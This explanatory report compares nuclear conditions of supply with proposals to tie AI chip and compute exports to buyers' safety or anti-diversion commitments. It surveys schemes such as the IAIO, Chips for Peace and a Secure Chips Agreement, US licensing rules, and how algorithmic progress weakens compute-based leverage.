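# Conditioning access to AI chips and compute on recipients' safety commitments

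## Nuclear safeguards, AI chips and what a condition of supply is

A condition of supply is a requirement a buyer must accept or meet before an exporter will sell, and must usually keep meeting for as long as the goods are in use. Governments attach such conditions to goods they think dangerous in the wrong hands. The nuclear trade has one of the oldest and most developed sets. Since 1992 the main nuclear exporters have had a common policy of selling reactors, fuel and related technology to countries without recognised nuclear weapons only if the buyer first puts all its nuclear material under international inspection.

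AI chips, the advanced processors that companies use to train and run large AI models, are now also a controlled export. The US government decides who may buy the most powerful ones and on what terms. Those terms could in principle include rules on how the buyer develops AI, backed by some form of inspection. People who propose this usually take the nuclear rules as their model.

### Four kinds of condition

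Conditions on chip sales differ first of all in their purpose.

| Kind | Purpose | What a buyer might have to accept |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Diversion condition | To keep chips, or access to them, from a person, place or use that the export terms forbid | Customer checks, reports, audits, checks on where the chips are |
| Safety condition | To govern how the buyer develops or deploys AI | Tests of models for dangerous capabilities, visits by outside evaluators |
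| Commercial condition | To benefit the exporter's economy | Investment pledges, a share of revenue |
| Strategic condition | To strengthen the exporter's alliances or weaken a rival | Exclusion of the rival's equipment |

A single deal can contain all four, and some requirements serve two purposes. Tight security at a data centre makes it harder to steal chips and also trained models, which matters to an exporter worried about safety. The kinds differ in what counts as a breach. Suppose a buyer keeps every chip in the agreed building and rents them only to approved customers, then trains a model there and releases it without testing whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. That buyer has met its diversion conditions but would have broken a safety condition requiring that test, if the exporter had set one.

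Conditions also differ in reach. An item-specific condition applies only to the exported goods, the site that holds them and what the buyer makes with them. A full-scope condition applies to all of a buyer's activity in the field, wherever its equipment came from. Any of the four kinds of condition could in principle be item-specific or full-scope. The nuclear exporters moved from item-specific to full-scope conditions over about two decades.

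### The nuclear model

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental body founded in 1957, uses inspections, accounting and monitoring, together called safeguards, to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. Under a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which is a treaty with the agency, a state puts all its nuclear material under safeguards. The state keeps accounts of the material, and inspectors compare those accounts with what they find. *Stronger International Safeguards as a Condition of Supply to Nuclear Energy Programs* (Bowen, 2021) lists seals, cameras and detectors among the agency's tools. Inspectors work partly by random sampling and concentrate on the stages of the fuel cycle that involve material someone could readily turn into a weapon.

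In 2024 the IAEA carried out more than 3,000 verification activities in the field, at over 1,300 facilities and other locations. A comprehensive safeguards agreement formally covers all of a state's nuclear material, but inspectors who mostly check what the state has declared can miss what it hides. Iraq's secret weapons programme and North Korea's undeclared plutonium work exposed this gap in the early 1990s. Bowen recounts that the agency responded with the Additional Protocol, a further agreement available since 1997 that gives inspectors more information and access so that they can look for undeclared activity. By 30 June 2025, according to the IAEA, 191 states had safeguards agreements in force and 144 of them also had Additional Protocols.

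The duty on exporters comes from the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970. The treaty recognises five nuclear-weapon states (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) and classes every other country as a non-nuclear-weapon state, including those that have since built weapons outside the treaty. Non-nuclear-weapon states that join must accept safeguards on all their nuclear material. Article III.2 bars parties from providing nuclear material, or equipment specially designed to process, use or produce it, to any non-nuclear-weapon state for peaceful purposes unless the material is under safeguards. The seller of a reactor must therefore ensure that safeguards cover its fuel and the plutonium it produces.

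This clause matters most for sales to countries that never joined the treaty, since they may have accepted no other obligation. But the treaty did not define the equipment it covered. Between 1971 and 1974, a group of 15 supplier states, later known as the Zangger Committee after its Swiss chairman, drew up a list. Exporters call it the trigger list because selling anything on it triggers a requirement for safeguards. The committee's latest working paper, reprinted in the NPT Briefing Book's *Export Controls* (2026), sets three conditions for sales to states outside the treaty. The buyer must not divert the material to nuclear explosives, it must accept IAEA safeguards on the material and the equipment, and it must not pass the goods to another state outside the treaty unless that state also accepts safeguards on them.

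In May 1974 India, which had not joined the treaty, exploded a nuclear device. The test showed suppliers that a buyer could misuse technology sold for peaceful purposes. Seven of them, including France, which was then outside the treaty, began meeting in London the next year. They became the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), which sets common export guidelines by consensus.

The group's first guidelines appear in the IAEA's *Communication Received from Certain Member States* (1978). Under their fourth paragraph, suppliers were to transfer trigger-list items "only when covered by IAEA safeguards". This condition was item-specific, but if a supplier sold the technology for enriching uranium or extracting plutonium from spent fuel, safeguards also had to cover the plants that the buyer later built with it. Under the version in the IAEA's *Communication Received from Certain Member States* (1992),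 suppliers would presume conclusively, for at least 20 years, that any new plant of the same type used the transferred technology. This was meant to prevent arguments about copying.

Under the 1978 rule, a buyer could still run one reactor under inspection and another, which it had built itself, without inspection. According to letters that accompanied the 1978 guidelines, Poland and Czechoslovakia had already decided to sell only where safeguards covered all of the buyer's nuclear activity. The Soviet Union said it would keep pressing the other suppliers to agree to the same principle.

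In 1990 a committee at the Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conference recommended full-scope safeguards as a necessary condition of supply. The NSG adopted that policy at a meeting in Warsaw in 1992, 14 years after its 1978 guidelines. The July 1992 edition of the guidelines still carried the 1978 wording, and the new rule entered the text with the 1995 revision. Paragraph 4(a), as printed in the IAEA's *Communications Received from Certain Member States* (2000), allows a transfer to a non-nuclear-weapon state only when that state has an agreement in force with the IAEA for safeguards on "all source and special fissionable material in its current and future peaceful activities".

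"Source material" means uranium in its natural or depleted form, and thorium. "Special fissionable material" means plutonium, enriched uranium and uranium-233. The 1978 rule required a seller to check for safeguards only at the site that would receive the goods. Since 1992 the seller has had to check every site in the country, because the rule covers "all" such material, including material at sites that received nothing from foreign suppliers and at "future" plants. A state with one reactor under safeguards and another outside them had to place the second under safeguards or stop buying from NSG members, with a few exceptions, such as contracts that predated the change. The same paragraph reserves each supplier's right to add its own conditions.

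The guidelines have no force in international law. Each of the 48 participating governments applies them through its own export licences, according to the NSG's account of itself, reproduced in the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026). The group takes no collective decisions on licence applications and has no formal secretariat. It provides a common minimum standard. The governments that adopted the guidelines in 1978 saw a need to "remove safeguards and non-proliferation assurances from the field of commercial competition". If only one supplier insists on inspections, it may lose the sale to another that does not.

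Nuclear safeguards have little to do with safety in the ordinary sense. An IAEA safeguards inspector checks whether plutonium is missing and does not assess whether the reactor might melt down. In the terms of the table above, the 1992 rule is a diversion condition with full-scope reach. Requiring chip buyers to adopt AI safety rules would copy the form of the nuclear condition, a demand on the buyer's whole sector in return for supply, but change what is demanded. There is a closer but narrow precedent. Bowen notes that since 2011 the NSG has asked buyers of enrichment and reprocessing technology, among several other requirements, to commit to the IAEA's safety standards.

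### Why AI chips invite the comparison

Few firms can make AI chips. Nvidia, in California, designs most of them. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) manufactures nearly all of the most advanced ones, and it prints their finest circuits with machines that only ASML, in the Netherlands, can build. Far fewer governments have control over this supply chain than the 48 in the NSG, so fewer would have to agree on a common rule. But Chinese firms, above all Huawei, also produce AI chips, and a buyer who dislikes American terms may turn to them.

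Large clusters of chips are also hard to hide. The H100, Nvidia's leading AI chip of 2022, draws up to 700 watts. A hundred thousand of them draw up to 70 megawatts, roughly the average demand of more than 50,000 American homes, excluding cooling and the rest of the servers. A site of that size needs a substation and a large cooling plant, which show up in satellite images and the local power company's records, so an inspector would know where to go. A few hundred chips in an ordinary office building would be harder to find, and a single chip can be carried by hand.

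AI chips also become outdated quickly. Nvidia introduced its Hopper generation in 2022 and the much faster Blackwell generation in 2024, and it has since planned new products every year. A buyer who wants to stay near the frontier has to keep buying new chips, and each purchase gives the supplier another chance to ask whether the buyer has kept its earlier promises. Nuclear suppliers have a similar opportunity because most power reactors need fresh fuel every year or two.

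### Where the comparison breaks down

Unlike reactor fuel, chips are not used up. A reactor eventually shuts down if fuel deliveries stop and the operator can find no other source, but a buyer cut off from new chips can go on training models in its existing data centre for years, at a growing disadvantage to competitors with newer equipment. Withholding the next shipment therefore threatens the buyer's future position more than its present operations. How much leverage this gives the supplier depends on how fast chips improve and how badly the buyer wants to keep up.

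Unlike fuel rods, AI chips are also general-purpose. The same processor can train a chatbot, screen molecules for a drug company or help to design a weapon. Nuclear exporters put items especially designed or prepared for nuclear use on the trigger list. They put machine tools and other goods with ordinary industrial uses on the dual-use list, which the NSG created in 1992. The group's account, in the version that the IAEA circulated in 2026, ties the full-scope requirement to the trigger list. For dual-use goods, suppliers are concerned with how the particular item will be used. An AI chip doesn't fit neatly on either list, because its makers design it specially for AI, but AI has many harmless uses. Anyone who cites the 1992 full-scope requirement as a precedent for chips is in effect treating them as trigger-list goods, and needs to justify doing so.

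Remote use has no real counterpart in the nuclear trade. A company in one country can rent compute, the processing power that chips supply, from another country over the internet, so the location of a chip does not reveal who is using it. Theft of a trained model is also harder to detect by taking inventory. Inspectors can weigh the plutonium left in a building to check whether any has been removed, but a model is a file, and a thief who copies it leaves the original in place. With material accounting, the core of the IAEA's method, inspectors can count the chips on a site, but they cannot learn directly what the buyer has trained on them or where the model has gone.

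For safety conditions, the biggest difference is that the nuclear rule could rely on an existing standard and existing inspectors. Paragraph 4(a) can be a single sentence because it refers to a standard form of agreement, which the IAEA had been signing with states for about two decades by 1992. The IAEA also had inspectors to carry it out, and states had largely agreed on its purpose, which was to keep civilian nuclear material from being used in weapons. AI has no common safety standard that a buyer could meet or fail, and no international inspectorate with a right to enter a data centre and check, although developers publish their own safety policies and some governments have set up institutes that test models. An exporter that wanted to copy the nuclear rule would first have to write a common standard, or else adopt its own national standard and ask foreign buyers to follow it.

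This gap matters less for conditions on diversion, because an exporter can specify where a chip should be and who may use it without first deciding what counts as safe AI.

### How a US chip export licence works

In the United States, the seller has to apply for permission to export controlled chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces the export controls, keeps a list of controlled goods, and its AI controls apply to chips whose performance exceeds set levels. If the chip and its destination require a licence, the exporter tells BIS who is buying the chips, who will use them, how many will be shipped and for what purpose. BIS consults the Departments of State, Defense and Energy and judges the application under a policy for that destination, which may favour approval or refusal. It can attach conditions to a licence, such as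 regular reports or a ban on resale, and breaking them violates US export law. The controls can also apply to chips made in Taiwan. Under the foreign direct product rule, US export law covers certain goods made abroad if the maker used specified American technology or software, or a plant whose essential equipment derives from it, and if the rule names the destination or buyer. TSMC's factories depend on American tools, and chip designers depend on American design software. A chip can therefore need a US licence even if it never enters the United States, and it may need another when its owner ships it from one foreign country to another.

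On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence", and US federal agencies are now supposed to write "super intelligence" or "SI" instead (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). The order left existing legal definitions unchanged for now (Dickey, *AI by any other name?*). *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reported in December that some agencies were still writing "AI". The change of name does not by itself alter which chips need a licence.

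## The case for tying chip sales to AI safety rules

People who favour safety conditions think that exporters already have a strong hold over AI chips and should use it to make buyers adopt AI safety rules. Their argument runs roughly like this:

1. Building the most capable AI systems takes very large numbers of advanced chips.
2. A handful of allied countries control the supply of those chips.
3. Buyers have to keep buying, because each generation of chips soon falls behind the next.
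4. Unsafe AI development in one country can harm people in all the others.
5. The supplier countries should therefore sell only to countries that accept safety rules, and buyers will accept the rules to keep their supply.

Three proposals from 2023 and 2024 design institutions based on this argument. Their conditions are full-scope, meaning that a government that wanted chips would have to regulate frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models of the day) throughout its territory. Countries that export chips would also have to regulate their own AI companies, whereas the five recognised nuclear-weapon states can export reactors on terms that they need not accept at home.

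### Certifying countries instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack et al., 2023) borrows much of its design from civil aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, sets minimum safety standards and audits how well each government oversees its airlines, but it leaves enforcement to governments. If the US Federal Aviation Administration finds that a country's oversight falls short of ICAO's standards, it can bar that country's airlines from operating in the United States. A government whose airlines want American passengers therefore has a good reason to comply.

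An International AI Organization (IAIO) would have a role like ICAO's. A group of aligned states could found it and admit others later. It would develop standards with national regulators, then certify each jurisdiction that had written the standards into law and could reliably enforce them. National regulators would deal with the companies. The IAIO would offer to monitor firms for governments that could not afford their own regulator.

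Trager and colleagues sketch one possible set of standards, under which every certified government would issue three kinds of licence:

- **For models.** Anyone training a model with more than about 10²⁴ operations (the individual calculations that chips perform, which engineers abbreviate as FLOP) would have to file plans in advance. The developer or a third party would then evaluate the risks the system could pose to society.
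- **For AI firms.** A firm that trains with more than a set amount of compute would have to show that its systems are secure and that it has obeyed the rules so far.
- **For data centres.** An operator with more than about 1,000 data-centre-grade chips would have to account for every such chip it bought, and could not provide compute to unlicensed firms or projects.

Members would refuse to import products whose supply chains included AI from uncertified jurisdictions, and could also refuse to export chips and other AI inputs to those jurisdictions. Certification would probably be only one requirement for an export licence, since governments would still have other reasons to refuse one.

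The most original part of the plan is its enforcement mechanism. Punishing a country that breaks an agreement usually takes political effort, which each member would rather leave to others. Trager and colleagues suggest making the trade bans a requirement for certification, so a member that kept trading with an offender would risk losing its own certificate. Enforcement would then happen by default, and members would have to organise to avoid it. This design would also make the arrangement somewhat fragile. If one of the largest markets left, others might follow, and the arrangement could shrink to a weaker version or collapse.

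### Chips for Peace

Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer who formerly worked at OpenAI, gives more attention to what members would get in return. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) takes its name from "Atoms for Peace", President Eisenhower's 1953 speech setting out the American view of how to promote peaceful nuclear technology while containing its dangers. The United States and its democratic allies would form the core of the proposed arrangement, and most other states could join if they accepted three commitments.

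Members would first regulate frontier AI at home, under common standards focused narrowly on preventing global catastrophes. Governments would monitor the largest users of cloud computing to identify who might be training a frontier model, and developers would test such models for dangerous capabilities before release. The scheme would no longer cover a model without dangerous capabilities, and each country could decide for itself how to treat it.

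Under the second commitment, countries that stood to gain most from AI would owe the others a share of the benefits, such as subsidised use of the best models, computing capacity reserved for running them, or cash. O'Keefe wants the recipients to take the lead in saying what they would find attractive. The benefits are meant to compensate them for the costs of regulation and to compete with offers of technology from China that come with fewer demands.

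Members would also coordinate to stop outsiders from undercutting the other two commitments. Their main tool would be export controls on chips, which they might extend to large amounts of cloud computing and to the weights of dangerous models (the numbers a model learns in training, which let anyone who has them run it). A central organisation would publish the standards, and each government would write them into its own law. To check compliance, the organisation's experts would inspect or evaluate members, members would review one another, and powerful members would use their intelligence services. A state that did not comply would risk being expelled and losing access to frontier hardware and software.

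The second and third commitments are in tension. Benefits have to be generous to attract members, but a state that has received chips or model weights can leave the agreement and keep them. O'Keefe recognizes this problem and calls for technical and political tools that would keep working after a member defects, but doesn't claim that they exist. The form of the benefit matters a good deal, because access to a model over the internet is easier to withdraw than a chip.

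### The Secure Chips Agreement

The plan closest to the nuclear model comes from Haydn Belfield of the University of Cambridge, whose *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) proposes two institutions. An International AI Agency would set standards for frontier AI, promote access to it, and monitor firms and data centres, eventually with its own inspectors. A Secure Chips Agreement would do for chips what Article III of the Non-Proliferation Treaty does for nuclear material. Its members would not export large quantities of the most advanced chips to any state that the agency had not found compliant.

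Belfield lays out four phases:

1. Each advanced AI chip gets a unique identity, and makers and sellers report every transfer to a registry. Reports from six companies would be enough to start: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta.
2. Suppliers keep a chain of custody. If a chip goes missing, the last recorded holder answers for it, and auditors check sites at random.
3. Members require security features on the chips themselves, such as location checks or a permission that the chip must keep renewing in order to work.
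4. Members withhold advanced chips from states that stay outside the agency or break its rules. A state that comes back into compliance can buy again.

Only the fourth phase is a safety condition. The first three mainly guard against chip diversion, which exporters might want to prevent for their own reasons. Belfield presents this as an advantage because governments can strengthen their export controls now and decide later whether to use them for safety. But the earlier phases don't commit a government to the fourth, so it could build the registry, the audits and the chip features and then stop.

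The agreement would affect a very small part of the chip trade. Belfield estimates that the most advanced AI chips are roughly one in 400,000 of all chips. The same terms would apply domestically, so a developer that refused government oversight could not accumulate enough chips for a frontier model.

### How much leverage the suppliers have

According to O'Keefe, the United States and its democratic allies in Asia and Europe contribute more than 90 per cent of the value of the chip supply chain. Belfield compares chipmaking with the nuclear trade. Each item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's dual-use list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, but many steps in making AI chips have only one to three, based in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea.

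The comparison slightly overstates how much more concentrated the supply of chips is. Dual-use goods have ordinary industrial uses, so one would expect many companies to make them, and the figure leaves out the trigger-list goods to which the full-scope nuclear condition applies. The point about concentration still holds for the best chips, but it is weaker for a buyer who would settle for Huawei's.

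The claim that buyers must keep buying chips comes mostly from Belfield, who argues that a stockpile goes out of date within years or even months. Having outdated chips matters less to a country that doesn't want to lead in AI.

Trager and colleagues, O'Keefe and Belfield all argue that unsafe AI in one country is a danger to all countries. Trager and colleagues point out that people can often use a model over the internet from any country, that thieves may copy it, and that someone could use AI to design a biological agent in one place and release it in another. O'Keefe adds that people could lose control of AI agents that run businesses or parts of government, and warns that countries may relax their rules to attract investment and talent. Belfield calls a country that did this a "compute haven", by analogy with a tax haven, and asks why chip-making countries would supply a place that undercut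 their own security and industry.

It is harder to show that access would be enough to secure compliance. Trager and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Steven Hoffman and colleagues that found international treaties with a trade component were much more likely to achieve their intended economic and social effects. That supports trade penalties in general, though governments may also find it easier to attach such penalties to agreements they already intend to keep. The IAIO plan relies less on chips than the other two. A country with its own chip factories would still want to sell its AI products to members, which the import ban would prevent. But customs officers cannot easily stop software at a border, and Trager and colleagues acknowledge that controls would have to evolve to work well on software.

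### Doubts the authors raise themselves

None of these authors thinks the nuclear rules can simply be copied. Trager and colleagues note that the great powers shared an interest in keeping other countries from acquiring nuclear weapons, which made the IAEA easier to govern. Their interests in AI diverge. Some might use international inspections to learn what their rivals' companies can do, which is the main reason the IAIO would leave inspection to national regulators. Setting standards could also leak secrets, because choosing a sensible compute threshold requires knowing how efficient the latest training methods are, and companies guard that knowledge closely.

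O'Keefe says nobody knows whether monitoring can verify compliance without imposing burdens that states and their citizens would reject, or how well devices built into chips would withstand a rich and determined adversary. Nuclear inspection took decades to develop. Belfield notes that the IAEA's model inspection agreement came thirteen years after the agency was founded, and expects AI inspections to be a long-term goal too. A condition that exporters adopted soon would therefore have to rest on weaker evidence, such as company documents and reports from national regulators.

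Government AI projects are another gap. Trager and colleagues leave military and intelligence systems out of their plan and hope that civilian rules will become a testing ground for military ones. O'Keefe expects Chips for Peace to work best if private companies do most frontier development, and worries that governments will be lenient with national champions or their own projects. The nuclear rule also allowed military programmes, but only in the five recognised weapon states. A chip rule that exempted every government's military work would let a buyer keep a dangerous project by moving it to the defence ministry.

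Belfield raises a complaint long made against the Non-Proliferation Treaty, that it unfairly divides states into two classes. Large chip importers without strong AI rules, such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, could resent the limits. Buyers would also have more reason to smuggle chips, find training methods that need less compute, or build their own chip industries. Belfield replies that export controls already create these incentives, and that smuggling was small and domestic production still years away when the paper was written. This reply works for countries that the controls already shut out, but a safety condition would extend the same incentives to countries that can now buy chips easily.

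China is the hardest case for all of these proposals. O'Keefe expects that if China builds an independent chip industry, Chips for Peace will be seriously weakened unless China is let in. Belfield thinks an agency made up of US allies is more likely than one that includes China, but argues that the agreement would at least offer China a way back to advanced chips, which the 2024 controls did not.

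### Later versions

The idea has been restated several times since. *Seizing Global AI Regulation*, published in JOLT Digest by Harvard's law and technology journal, endorses Chips for Peace, which it summarizes as access to AI infrastructure in return for rigorous safety standards. It also discusses what the United States would gain by sharing its best technology. While O'Keefe would start with democratic allies and build outward, the article proposes inviting countries that could one day make their own chips, even if they are not fully like-minded, because they could form a rival bloc.

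Some later proposals would stop frontier training above a certain size. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) describe a "Compute Pause Button", a set of export controls, production limits, licences and chip features that would prevent any training run above a compute threshold. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) lists chip tracking, international supply-chain standards and coordinated controls among the steps to prepare for a treaty. These plans use the same leverage to demand much more, and a buyer has less reason to accept a ban than a licence. They also share a weakness with the earlier proposals. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), it seems difficult to make joint export controls robust against a member that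 later decides to break them.

The restatement that departs furthest from the nuclear model is by Gomes (2026), an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District. *The Open-Weight Paradox* proposes a "safety-conditioned export framework" in which the chips themselves enforce the conditions. Manufacturers would build in tamper-resistant modules, and chips with these modules could be exported to many more countries. The modules would initially enforce three rules. Chips would keep a signed record of every training run above a threshold set well below the frontier. The most capable models would run only on approved hardware, so that nobody could copy them freely. Every chip would check in periodically with a licensing authority, or lose some of its capability until it did.

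An international body would also verify that developers had completed safety evaluations. A breach would lead first to mandatory repairs and closer monitoring, then to suspension of the certificate, and in serious cases to coordinated export controls. Regional organisations such as the African Union, ASEAN and Mercosur would do much of the checking, which would give buyers' own institutions a share in it. Gomes concedes that verifying total training compute at scale is still a research problem. The three starting rules are also much weaker than the licences in the IAIO plan, because they record what buyers train but don't restrict it.

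### Whether frontier AI still needs so many chips

The whole argument depends on the premise that more compute will keep driving AI progress. Belfield acknowledges this, warning that the proposals would be "much less motivating" if algorithms improved significantly. OpenAI trained GPT-4 with about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, some 10,000 times as many as GPT-2, and in 2024 Belfield thought another increase of that size was possible by 2030. Such a training run would occupy tens of millions of H100-class chips and draw five gigawatts, so only a few companies or governments could attempt it, and nobody could hide it.

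Training compute has since grown much more slowly than that path implied, at least at one leading company. According to the Chinese news report *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026), Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief architect, disclosed in December 2026 that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and many with far fewer. Some of those models advanced the frontier. McCandlish credits better algorithms with much of the recent gains in capability, according to the Taiwanese report *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (自由時報, 2026). Belfield notes that 10²⁶ operations had become a common threshold for extra government scrutiny. A safety condition that used this threshold would have missed most of Anthropic's models that year, while the IAIO plan's lower limit of 10²⁴ would probably have covered the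 important ones.

Performing 10²⁶ operations in three months would take roughly 32,000 H100s, assuming each chip can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second and developers get 40 per cent of that in practice. A cluster of that size draws more than 20 megawatts before cooling, so an inspector could still find it, but it is hundreds of times smaller than the one Belfield projects for 2030.

The compute needed to reach a given capability also keeps falling. Barnett (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimates that it falls about threefold a year. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate about sixfold. If the threefold rate held, the training run that took 32,000 H100s would take about 1,200 after three years. At the sixfold rate, it would take about 900 after two. Both figures are close to the 1,000-chip threshold at which the IAIO plan starts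 to license data centres, and newer chips would lower them further. A forum post of December 2025, *catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, suggests that the requirement falls far faster still for developers catching up to the leaders. One commenter objected that the estimate depends on a few models, such as Grok 3, whose makers had used enormous amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods.

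backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, called Anthropic's disclosure really bad news for most proposed agreements that rely on verifying compute. Vladimir Nesov, another user of the forum, replied that it depends on how much compute the most dangerous capabilities require. "Most" Claude models may not include the largest ones. Nesov guesses that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.0 took about 3 × 10²⁶ operations, and that the methods of late 2026 would still need about 10²⁶ to match it. These are an outsider's estimates, since Anthropic has not given figures for each model, but they show why the disclosure leaves the first premise damaged and not refuted.

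Developers also use compute to discover better algorithms. They have to test ideas, and tests run on chips. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which the rate of software progress is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45.

With the same labour, a laboratory that lost half its research compute would make progress about 27 per cent more slowly, and one that lost nine-tenths would slow by about 65 per cent. These figures depend on assumed exponents, but Barnett also argues, in general terms, that restricting compute may slow the algorithmic progress that would otherwise make the restriction obsolete. Some advances also favour whoever has the most chips. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out that the Transformer, the design behind modern language models, has a larger advantage over the design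 it replaced as developers scale up.

Anthropic's spending also suggests that a company needs many more than a few tens of thousands of chips to stay at the frontier, since it would otherwise have little reason to pay for so many. Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Much of the money presumably goes to experiments and running models for customers.

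Open-weight models, which anyone can download, also weaken the link between access to chips and danger. A country could refuse every safety rule, download a capable model and remove its safeguards without training a large model itself. Gomes cites an experiment in which researchers removed a commercial model's safety training with as few as ten examples, for less than 20 cents.

Access to advanced chips remains valuable enough for suppliers to bargain with, even where refusing it would no longer prevent dangerous development. Withholding chips can delay a country that wants to train a model of a given capability, but each year of algorithmic progress reduces the number of chips it needs, and in time it may manage with those it already owns or can smuggle. The same country would still need large numbers of advanced chips to compete with the leaders or to run AI across its whole economy. This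 favours plans that most buyers want to join over plans that rely on keeping a determined outsider from building a dangerous model at all.

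## The case for conditions that only prevent diversion and hostile use

Many US security analysts want conditions on chip sales to do no more than keep chips, rented computing power and the weights of advanced models away from China and other adversaries. A buyer would have to show where its chips are and who uses them, but not that its models are safe.

BIS takes a similar view of its own job. In November 2026 it extended its controls to computing power that customers use remotely. Its press release (BIS, 2026) gives the aims as promoting American technology worldwide and stopping anyone from exploiting it "in ways that threaten U.S. national security". The rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (BIS, 2026), lists weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage and disinformation among the things a hostile power could pursue with advanced models. Its controls depend mainly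 on who receives the computing power.

### Why keep the aim narrow

Keeping advanced chips from China has broad support in Washington. Senior lawmakers of both parties were pressing for tighter controls in November 2026, according to IANS's *US senators push tougher China AI chip curbs* (2026). Important allies have also helped, including the Netherlands, where the chip-equipment maker ASML is based. An exporter that pursues only this aim can build on existing cooperation, whereas governments would have to negotiate a common AI safety standard from the beginning. But allies who agree about China may still object to limits on their own purchases.

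Compliance is also mostly a matter of fact. Inspectors would agree on what they need to establish, such as whether a chip is in the approved country or whether a customer has a Chinese parent company, though they may struggle to find the answer. The Chip Security Act, a bill that Congress was still negotiating in November 2026, would require exported chips to have a mechanism for "reliable verification of whether the product has been illegally diverted" (quoted in Rehman, 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*).

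This argument is stronger for conditions on where chips are than for conditions on how they are used. In *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, a memo from the Institute for Security and Technology, Tang and Tran (2026) note that shell companies can hide the real user and that the line between civilian and military work in China is blurred. A condition against hostile use may therefore require judging intentions, which is not much easier than judging safety.

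American law, chiefly the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, already provides most of the powers needed to prevent diversion and hostile use. Remote use was a gap, because BIS advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that its regulations did not cover cloud computing. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that, until November 2026, a foreign data centre could rent out chips to customers in countries that needed a licence to import them. The new rule narrows the gap by requiring a licence for the chips themselves if the seller knows that a data centre will use them to serve such customers on a large scale. A safety condition would stretch the law further. BIS could probably defend a requirement to test whether AI models help with biological weapons as a national security measure, but a general duty to develop AI carefully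 would be harder to justify.

The last argument is that the United States could lose cooperation it needs for security if it makes safety demands. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) warns that if Washington restricted chip sales to close allies, Japan and the Netherlands might refuse to tighten controls on chip-making equipment, or even relax existing ones. Chinese chipmakers could then catch up quickly. Tang and Tran add that strict customer checks raise fears of spying and give a country more reason to build its own computing capacity.

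These warnings concern security restrictions, so they count against diversion conditions too. Safety evaluators would probably arouse more suspicion because they would examine a buyer's models as well as its customer list. The amount of added suspicion would depend on whether the buyer already planned to test its models.

### Looser rules for more secure chips

A ban strict enough to stop smuggling has to cover every country that smugglers might use, so it also shuts out honest buyers. In rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, Tao Burga proposes basing the restrictions on how secure a chip is. BIS would state in advance what protection a chip needs to qualify for looser licensing. Chipmakers would then compete to build that protection, because they could sell a more secure chip to more customers.

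Burga, a fellow at the Institute for Progress, designed the proposal for the system that the Biden administration issued in January 2025, which sorted countries into close allies, arms-embargoed states and a large middle group. Under an exception for small orders, each company in the middle group could import up to 26.9 million units of "total processing performance" a year without a licence. This measure combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit was about 1,700 H100s, worth some $42.5 million. The limit applied to each company rather than to the country as a whole, and a smuggler could set up a shell company within days for a few thousand dollars.

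Burga would lower the limit to 3.2 million units, or about 200 H100s, in the places where diversion seemed likeliest. Chips with a new "High Security" certificate would keep the old limit. If a maker sold an H100-class chip in a plain version and a certified one, a local company could import these numbers each year under the exception:

| Buyer's country | Plain version | Certified version |
| --- | --- | --- |
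| Malaysia | 200 | 1,700 |
| Poland | 1,700 | 1,700 |
| China | None | None |

A Malaysian company that wanted 1,000 chips could get them all without a licence if it chose the certified version, but would need a licence for 800 of them if it chose the uncertified one. Certification makes no difference in Poland, which isn't on Burga's list of risky destinations, or in China, where a determined government that had the chips might defeat the protection.

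To earn the certificate, a maker would have to convince BIS that its design has at least one of two features. The first would let BIS and the exporter check regularly, perhaps every month, that a chip has not moved to a forbidden country. The second would make the chip much less useful for forbidden purposes, for example by slowing its connections to other chips so that nobody could train a large model on it. With either feature, tampering would have to be difficult or leave traces, and removing the protection from a thousand chips should cost far more than removing it from one. BIS would consider location checks after 60 days and the second feature after ten months.

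One certificate would cover every identical chip. BIS has too few staff to test designs itself, so the maker would have to prove that the protection works, for instance by hiring independent evaluators or paying hackers to look for flaws. The maker would also have to report any evidence that someone had bypassed the protection, and BIS could then withdraw the certificate.

Under the lower limit, a smuggler who wanted 10,000 plain chips would need 50 shell companies instead of six. These would still cost little compared with a $250 million order, though investigators might notice 50 new companies more easily. Six companies could still import 10,000 certified chips, but if those chips had location checks, they would have to keep reporting from an approved country, and any that stopped would attract attention.

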